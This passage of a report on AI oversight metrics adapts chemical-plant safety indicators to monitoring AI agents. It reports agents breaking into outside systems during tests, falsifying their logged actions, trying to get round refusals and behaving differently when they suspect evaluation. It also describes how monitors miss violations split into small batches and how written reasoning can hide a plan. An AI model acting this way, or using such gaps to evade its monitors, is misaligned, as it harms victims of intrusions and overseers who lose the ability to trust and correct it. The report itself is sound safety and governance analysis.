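| Tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes | A model that writes twice as much reasoning per task halves its rate |

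OpenAI found that agents using exceptionally high reasoning effort drove the Hugging Face incident. Tokens are therefore also a flawed denominator, because the extra tokens used in the most dangerous runs would lower the developer's incident rate.

The conditions in which agents run matter even more. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during such evaluations, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Suppose agents cross a limit 100 times per million hours in internal tests and once per million hours in customer use. If tests are 10 per cent of all hours, the combined rate is about 11. If customer use grows until tests are only 5 per cent, the combined rate falls to about 6, although neither setting has become safer. A developer should therefore publish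 separate rates for tests and customer use.

Agent-hours also conflict with the OECD's advice that denominators should not themselves depend on safety. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack, which would have reduced agent-hours and made the rate for the period look worse.

A better denominator may be the number of opportunities to misbehave, as with the chemical manufacturer that divided incidents by changes. An agent has one such opportunity each time another system refuses its request. If agents met 10,000 refusals in a month and tried to get round 20 of them, the rate would be 0.2 per cent, regardless of how fast they ran or how much they wrote. This rate could miss an agent that finds a working password online, because it may never meet a refusal.

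OpenAI has published something close to a misbehaviour rate for its internal coding agents. AiNews reports that a monitor reviewed tens of millions of their runs, and that each of the most common kinds of misbehaviour affected less than 1 per cent of traffic. One per cent of ten million runs is 100,000, so readers need the count as well as the share.

### Who notices

Refinery staff can hardly miss a large release, and neighbours may see the smoke. But neither AI case was discovered through the developer's monitoring of the agents involved.

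Hugging Face caught the July attack itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI named its own models as the source. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned activity inside its own network, and the link to Hugging Face emerged a day later. During these tests, OpenAI was not running its monitors that read agents' written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current version of those monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

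An alert alone might not have been enough. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity, and responders traced it to the same kind of test. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. Like BP's managers, they had a warning but no rule for responding to it.

In the Medicare case, the victim also failed to notice the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. OpenAI found it in a review of billions of runs that it began after the Hugging Face attack, so the breach might still be unknown if Hugging Face had missed its intruder.

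The same review led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations. At the October hearing, Anthropic, a rival developer, said it had found no such cases involving Australian government websites. Nobody can tell whether Anthropic's agents behaved better without knowing how much of its records each company searched. Alarm testing has the same problem, since a site that tests half its alarms finds only about half the failures.

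Unlike the hazardous materials whose releases RP 754 counts, AI agents can also interfere with the records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of their logged actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, all on a small scale.

Reports from victims would provide a partial check on a developer's own count. Suppose a developer finds 40 crossings in a year, other organisations independently report 20, and ten appear on both lists. The developer has found half of the crossings that outsiders know about. If it finds half of all crossings, the total is about 80. The two lists together contain 50, so about 30 appear on neither. The true total is probably higher, since both sides will tend to notice the most obvious intrusions. Still, outside reports allow a rough estimate of how many crossings everyone missed, which a developer could not make from its own data.

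Victims cannot see why an agent acted as it did, so someone independent also needs access to the developer's logs. METR has called for outside investigations of such incidents, which according to The Decoder could take weeks or months. For METR's own work at OpenAI, three investigators spent six days on the premises, read unredacted transcripts and took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They said that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The CSB, by contrast, could investigate Texas City without BP's permission.

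### The case for and against a public count

The best reason to publish a tiered count is that companies currently choose what to disclose. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced regular public reports on models that act against their intended goals or instructions. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes targets of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those needing a minor investigation. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, and The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack would have been one of them. By contrast, RP 754 requires companies to always publish their most serious events. OpenAI also warns that its reports do not show how often misalignment occurs, so readers cannot use them as a count.

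A tiered count would also record the boundary crossings that come before a disaster. The EU code and SB 53 have no obvious category for an agent that quietly leaves its test environment and does no measurable harm. A company required to log every such escape in Tier 3 would have recorded one on 26 May and had reason to ask in June why there were more.

One argument against comparing developers by their counts of serious events is that such events are too rare. Suppose one developer averages one Tier 1 event a year and another averages two. If events are independent, the worse developer will report as few events as the better one, or fewer, in about 39 per cent of years. Tier 3 counts would be larger, but agents that share a weakness or a message board can produce hundreds of entries from one fault.

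There is also no agreed scale of harm for AI incidents, which is a reason to begin with a crude one and treat the first year's figures as a trial, as API did with its 2011 figures. API's severity points are open to the same complaint, but its tiers have let companies count releases consistently.

The strongest objection to a count is that it rewards developers for not looking for incidents. OpenAI has said that its review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. Under a public count, that review would have given OpenAI by far the worst record in the industry, while a developer that deleted its logs would have reported zero incidents. The law has the same flaw, because every legal deadline starts when the developer finds out about an incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's position that a report is not an admission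 of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report but not the fear of bad publicity.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries and discusses near-miss reporting and whether a regulator or another kind of agency should receive reports. For AI, the recipient could differ by tier. Developers could publish every Tier 1 event by name and send Tier 3 counts in confidence to a body that cannot fine them. Each count should come with the share of agent runs that the developer searched and the number of events that someone else found first. Readers could then discount a report of no events from a developer that had searched only 2 per cent of its runs.

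Australia may be the first to face these choices in law. Its government is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. If lawmakers copy the existing rules and count the reporting deadline from discovery, another incident like the Medicare case could go unreported for as long as nobody looks for it.

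## Which principles carry over to measures of AI oversight

HSG254 is written for major hazard sites, but HSE says that other enterprises can use the guide's method if they need a high level of assurance that their systems keep working as intended. A company that lets an AI agent act on its behalf has that need, because a check on the agent can stop working without anyone noticing, just as an overfill alarm can.

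Suppose a company uses an AI agent to install updates and tidy files on its own servers. An automated monitor checks each action, and a person reviews the ones it flags as suspicious. The company has written rules for the agent, and any action that breaks one is a violation. For example, the agent must not switch off a security check, and it needs approval to delete more than 100 files in a day.

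These are the invented records for one quarter:

- The agent took two million actions, and the monitor flagged 1,500 of them.
- Reviewers found 30 violations among the flags and stopped them all. They looked at 1,350 of the flags within an hour.
- Twelve more violations came to light later, when engineers complained about missing files and someone searched the logs. The monitor had flagged none of them. All 12 stayed inside the company's own systems and hurt nobody.
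- Staff planted 200 test cases, and the monitor flagged 190.
- The company changed the agent or the monitor eight times, and retested the monitor before six of those changes took effect.

| Design | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HSG254, lagging | Violations found later that the monitor missed | 12 |
| HSG254, leading | Share of planted test cases caught | 95%, within a tolerance of 90% |
| OECD, outcome | Share of known violations that the monitor flagged | 30 of 42, or 71% |
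| OECD, activities | Share of changes that followed a fresh test of the monitor | 6 of 8, or 75% |
| RP 754, Tier 3 | Violations stopped after a flag; violations that got past the monitor | 30; 12 |
| RP 754, Tier 4 | Share of planted test cases caught; share of flags reviewed within an hour | 95%; 90% |

The desired safety outcome behind the HSG254 pair is that the monitor flags every violation in time for someone to stop it. Human review is a second control, and under HSE's method it would have its own pair of indicators, such as violations that a reviewer approved and the share of flags reviewed on time.

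The OECD's list has no topic for AI agents, so the company has to write its own target in the OECD's style: "violations are detected before they cause harm". The company's activities indicator is a share rather than a yes-or-no question because the answer to "is there a procedure for retesting the monitor?" would have been "yes" even though nobody tested the two changes.

All 42 violations fit Keim's description of Tier 3, because each challenged a barrier without causing a Tier 1 or Tier 2 event. The violations the monitor caught and those it missed should be counted separately, because a better monitor raises the first count and lowers the second, and the total might not change. Tiers 1 and 2 would be empty, so the public would hear nothing about the quarter.

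### Twelve misses and a good test result

The two indicators in the HSG254 pair conflict. If the monitor caught real violations as often as planted ones, it would have missed one or two while catching 30. The company found 12 misses, and chance is a very poor explanation for a gap that large.

Under HSE's rule, this pattern would point to a problem with the control, while under the OECD's it would point to a problem with the activities indicator. The company can test both explanations with little effort by running the 12 missed actions through the monitor again.

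Suppose the monitor flags three of the 12 missed cases this time. The logs show that it was offline when the agent took those three actions, so the fault lies in how the company runs it. The other nine get through again. In each, the agent deleted thousands of files in batches of 20, and the monitor reads one action at a time, so no single batch looks suspicious. The monitor has a blind spot, as HSE's rule would suggest. The tests had the same one, as the OECD's rule would suggest, because none of the 200 planted cases involved batches.

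The company then replaces 20 of its planted cases with batch deletions. The monitor catches two of these and 171 of the other 180, so the share caught falls to 86.5 per cent, below the tolerance. Managers who see only the chart will think the monitor has got worse since last quarter, though only the test has become harder. Someone needs to mark the change of test on the chart, or staff will learn that improving the tests gets them into trouble.

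### When a model recognises the test

Tests that differ from real use are an old problem. At Texas City, the test of the blowdown drum's alarm was unrealistic, but technicians could have fixed it permanently by changing the procedure. An AI model is harder to test because it may behave differently when a situation looks like a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes work by Needham and colleagues on the clues that reveal a scenario is a test. These include vocabulary typical of evaluations, a tool for submitting answers and an unusually formal exchange. Models and people largely agreed on which scenarios looked authentic.

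According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it pursued the goals its developer intended. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites reports of the same behaviour in models from Google and OpenAI and in models that anyone can download.

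How often it happens varies a great deal between tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of about 9 per cent of transcripts for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, the rates were 19 per cent when a model answered a single request and 6 per cent when it acted, saw the result and continued. Most of those episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All such figures miss any suspicion that a model does not write down.

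It is less clear how much suspicion affects behaviour. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference, a test that aroused it in half the episodes would show an unsafe rate of about 32 per cent, compared with 39 per cent in ordinary use. But a model may be more likely to suspect a test when the danger is obvious, and it might have refused in those cases anyway. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that the right answer in a simulated test might be to refuse, then decided that the expected action was probably to pour the liquid, and poured it.

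That episode shows why a single rate of evaluation awareness is a poor indicator. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that evaluators should report the different kinds of awareness separately, because they affect behaviour differently. A model that thinks it is taking a capability test may comply with a request that it would refuse if it thought it was taking a safety test.

Evaluation awareness can also make an improvement impossible to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* describes training by OpenAI and Apollo that reduced covert behaviour in tests but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognising tests better. The paper proposes restricting safety claims once evaluators have documented that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The invented company could then claim only that its monitor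 catches 95 per cent of certain kinds of planted violation, not 95 per cent of all violations.

The planted cases avoid part of the problem. Putting an agent in a tempting situation is a useful test only if the agent doesn't notice that it is being tested. Planting a violation tests the monitor instead, so the agent's suspicions don't affect the result. But many monitors are language models too, and one might flag a planted case because it looks artificial. The company can reduce this risk by building its cases from recorded violations, such as the nine batch deletions, but these include only the kinds of violation it has already found.

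### Monitors that read an agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor that reads it may catch a plan before the agent carries it out. The chain of thought then works like the level gauge on the Texas City tower, and the company needs to know whether it still reflects the model's actual reasoning.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) names two main ways chain-of-thought monitoring can fail. A model may write no reasoning, or may write reasoning in a form that hides its meaning. The paper doesn't require the text to reflect the model's reasoning perfectly, as long as a monitor can see what the model used the text to think about.

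Even that may be too hopeful. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that a model can fail to reveal its plan even when it can't reach an answer without writing out the steps.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a possible leading indicator. It tests whether a person could follow the reasoning, and is intended to give early warning if reasoning becomes harder to monitor in general. Detecting a model that plans a safe answer and then gives a harmful one would need a separate test. A company that monitors an agent's reasoning would therefore want two leading indicators, the readability of the reasoning and the share of planted cases caught. If the first falls while the second holds steady, the planted cases probably contain older, clearer reasoning than the agent now writes.

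### Outcomes, pairs and tolerances

HSE tells companies to state each control's outcome first, which relies on people agreeing what counts as failure. At a storage site they mostly do, because they can tell whether hexane has escaped from the tank. The invented company's rule about deleting 100 files is nearly as clear. A rule that the agent must "act in the customer's interest" is vaguer, so one reviewer might call a deletion a violation while another called it a sensible tidy-up. The company can test a rule by having two reviewers judge the same 100 actions. If they disagree about 20 of them, the rule needs rewriting before anyone counts violations. HSE's instruction can be applied to AI this way, though it takes work.

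Pairing a leading with a lagging indicator is harder to transfer to AI oversight, because it depends on failures being detected. A leaking hose leaves a puddle or a smell, but an agent's violation may leave only a line in a log. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal went unnoticed until the company searched its old records.

Random checks won't fill the gap unless they cover a very large number of actions. Suppose 60 unnoticed violations remain among the agent's two million actions, or three in every 100,000. A reviewer who checks 1,000 actions at random has about a 3 per cent chance of finding at least one, and would have to check about 100,000 for a 95 per cent chance. Searching the riskiest actions first, such as changes to security settings, makes more sense, though reviewers then learn little about the rest. Any report of zero missed violations should include the number of actions searched.

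The other half of the principle, investigating disagreement, already has a counterpart in medicine. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes monitoring of AI that reads medical images at several healthcare facilities. When performance falls or a disagreement appears, clinical administrators can review the cases and feed their conclusions back into the monitoring.

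HSE's rule that managers set the tolerance carries over easily, because the engineer who built a monitor has the same reason as a maintenance supervisor to choose a figure that is easy to meet. Unlike the supervisor, the engineer can also make the monitor flag more of everything, which raises the share of planted cases it catches. If the 1,500 flags became 15,000, reviewers would face about 230 every working day instead of 23, and might start approving them unread. Managers should therefore also set a tolerance for the number of flags per reviewer.

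Choosing the number is harder than deciding who should choose it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) says that nobody yet knows what level of monitorability is enough for safety in a given use, and the same is true of catch rates. The company can at least work backwards from the harm it would accept. If it expects 40 violations a quarter and will tolerate four getting through, the monitor must catch 90 per cent. But if a new version of the agent attempts 400, the same catch rate lets 40 through, so the required rate needs revising whenever the number of attempts changes.

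Chance affects these scores too. With 200 planted cases, a monitor with a true catch rate of 90 per cent will usually score between 86 and 94 per cent. Managers who react to every small dip, such as a reading of 89 per cent, will soon lose patience with the measure.

The OECD guidance adds that a company's procedures should state what to do when a figure crosses its threshold. The invented company could decide in advance that if the figure falls below 90 per cent, the agent may not delete anything without approval until the monitor passes again. OpenAI's on-call staff had no such rule when they received the alert in June 2026.

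### Definitions, exposure and publication

API can fix the definition of a Tier 1 release because publishing it doesn't change how hexane behaves. AI incident counts could also use a fixed, published definition if lawmakers settle which boundaries matter. This is harder to apply to measures of a control, such as the share of planted violations a monitor catches. Two developers' catch rates are comparable only if their monitors face the same planted cases, but once someone publishes the cases, a developer can train its monitor on them. The catch rate would then rise without the monitor getting better at catching new kinds of violation.

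*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) suggests a compromise that fixes what developers should disclose but lets them use the best method of measurement available at the time. It sets out five conditions that monitoring of a model's reasoning depends on and proposes one indicator for each. The conditions form a chain, so if several indicators look bad at once, the earliest one shows where monitoring first failed. This helps identify the cause better than RP 754's tiers do, but readers could not use the results to rank developers, because one may have used harder tests than another.

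An outside body could restore some comparability by running a secret, frequently replaced set of cases through several developers' monitors. It would need funding and access to the monitors, and none of the three industrial schemes provides a model for such a body.

Dividing by exposure requires a stable measure of activity. Hours worked roughly serve this purpose at a refinery, but AI agents have no equivalent yet. If an agent starts taking twice as many small steps to do the same work, its missed violations per million actions halve. It is better to divide by the number of known violations, as in the OECD outcome indicator, although this leaves out violations that nobody has found. The problem is smaller when measuring a control by the share of planted cases it catches, because staff choose how many cases to plant.

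The case for separating public from internal measures is stronger for AI than for refineries. API reserves Tiers 3 and 4 for internal use because plants differ too much for fair comparison, and companies' monitors differ at least as much. A company that published its monitor's blind spot for small batches would also help anyone who wanted to misuse the agent, whereas publishing overdue valve tests does not make a refinery's valves more likely to fail. The published description might also end up in the training data of later models.

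That justifies secrecy about the particular cases that a monitor misses, but not about everything in the lower tiers. The invented company could safely publish that it tested the monitor before only six of eight changes. Outsiders would learn something important about the company's discipline from this figure, which would be of almost no use to an attacker.

### Topic lists and reviews

The OECD's list of topics draws on the experience of a wide range of experts and a long record of chemical accidents. AI oversight has no comparable record, so its first lists will have larger gaps. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* doesn't claim that its five conditions are complete, but it reports that every failure mode found in its literature search violates at least one of them. That makes the list a reasonable start for monitors that read a model's reasoning.

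Some of the OECD's questions carry over to AI oversight with only a change of noun. Under procedures, the OECD asks whether a company has rules for bypassing safety-critical alarms, including who may authorise it, what records staff keep and how many alarms may be out of action at once. An AI company could ask the same about its monitors. Anyone who received a figure for the share of agent runs with every monitor switched on would have seen the gap in OpenAI's monitoring during the July tests. Under contractor safety, the OECD asks whether contractors follow the same requirements as employees. The invented company could ask whether agents supplied by another firm pass through the same monitor as its own.

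How often to apply the last principle, regular review, depends on how fast the site changes. HSE's interval of a few years suits a tank farm, where the pumps and alarms may be the same as last year. Anthropic issued safety assessments of at least two new versions of its Claude Opus model in the first five months of 2026. Controls also change quickly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was tightening its limits on network access and permissions across its research systems, and rewriting a safety rulebook that it admitted was outdated.

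A fixed schedule is therefore a poor way to decide when to test a monitor. The OECD says companies should collect data often enough to detect changes in safety-critical systems in time to act. For an AI agent, this means testing the monitor before each new model, tool or permission takes effect. A company that waited for the quarterly report might get a figure for a monitor it had already replaced.

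Long averages are also of little use when systems change rapidly. A five-year average of an agent's violations, like the ones API publishes for releases, would mix many different models. But software is quick to test. The storage site with 40 alarms needed five years to do 200 annual tests, whereas a company can put 200 planted cases through a monitor in an afternoon. Suppose the monitor normally misses 5 per cent, and managers investigate if it misses 15 or more of the 200. If the miss rate is still 5 per cent, they will get a false warning about 8 per cent of the time. If it has doubled, they will detect the change about 91 per cent of the time. These figures assume that each case is an independent test, and 200 versions of the same violation would be closer to one test than to 200.

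### Safety cases and developers' frameworks

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In Britain, the COMAH sites with the most dangerous material write a similar document called a safety report. HSE expects the report to describe their controls in full, so the sites can use it as a list from which to choose indicators. An AI developer could use its safety case in the same way.

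Research on AI safety cases has been slower to address what should happen after release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which concerns the most capable models, left open when and how developers should update a case once a system is in use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases about alignment have neglected assurance through the rest of a system's life, and some readers have concluded that developers can stop testing once they have made their argument. The paper rejects this conclusion, noting that the military keeps re-evaluating its plans for software and hardware until it takes them out of service. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* found a pattern of continuous recertification in other safety-critical fields, with the argument and its evidence changing along with the system.

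*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests a more exact use for indicators, updating the probability that a claim in the safety case is true. The paper leaves the method to future work, but the invented monitor can illustrate how it might work. Suppose that reviewers of the safety case are 90 per cent sure that the monitor catches 95 per cent of real violations, and think that otherwise it catches 70 per cent. The monitor then misses two of the first ten known violations. That result is about three times as likely if the monitor catches 70 per cent, so the reviewers' confidence should fall from 90 to about 74 per cent. They would have to set a tolerance beforehand for how low their confidence may fall before the company restricts the agent.

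Developers' published frameworks for managing serious risks contain some of the same ideas. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that three developers' policies typically provide for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. All three developers intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards, which would help to prevent a control's owner from setting its tolerances. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers released models and, in some cases, internal models that might get round oversight. Covering internal models matters because agents that customers never use can still cause violations, as the Hugging Face attack showed. OpenAI (2026) says that its internal practices go beyond what the law requires.

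Independent reviewers have found AI developers' safety frameworks vague about measurement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 23 per cent for how it monitors key control indicators, which show whether safeguards still work. That developer said it may update its safety cases and safeguards if monitoring after release makes this necessary. The reviewers commended this but wanted to know what would make an update necessary. HSE would ask for the same thing, because without a tolerance nobody can tell when the evidence is bad enough to act on.

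### Which principles transfer best

The principles below are ordered by how much of each carries over from chemical plants to AI oversight and how much work it takes to adapt the rest, not by importance.

| Order | Principle | What it relies on in a plant | What AI oversight needs instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State each control's outcome first | Agreement on what failure is | Written rules that two reviewers apply alike |
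| 2 | Someone other than the owner sets the tolerance | Managers free of the owner's incentives | A second tolerance, for false alarms |
| 3 | Separate public from internal measures | Different controls at different sites | Secrecy about blind spots only |
| 4 | Review the set regularly | Slow change | A fresh test before every change |
| 5 | Use a topic list | A long record of accidents | A borrowed list that grows with each incident |
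| 6 | Pair the measures and investigate disagreement | Failures that come to light, and tests like real use | A search for missed violations, and test cases built from real ones |
| 7 | Divide by exposure | A stable measure of activity | Opportunities for a violation, counted separately |
| 8 | Fix definitions outside the firm | Events that stay the same when someone defines them | Secret test cases that an outside body keeps replacing |

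The first two principles deal with people, who have to agree on what they want and tend to be lenient with their own work. This is as true of engineers at an AI company as of engineers at a refinery. Regular review ranks higher than one might expect, given that the condition it depends on is not met at all, because software can be tested often with little effort.

Pairing ranks sixth because a company has to fund a search that a chemical site gets partly for free. It is still the repair to fund first. An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test will keep producing excellent test results, and pairing, through its lagging indicator, is the only one of these eight principles that requires someone to check what the agent does the rest of the time.

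Definitions written by outsiders rank last only for measures of controls. They would rank much higher for serious incidents, because an outsider can define an incident, such as entry into someone else's system, without giving the developer anything to train on.
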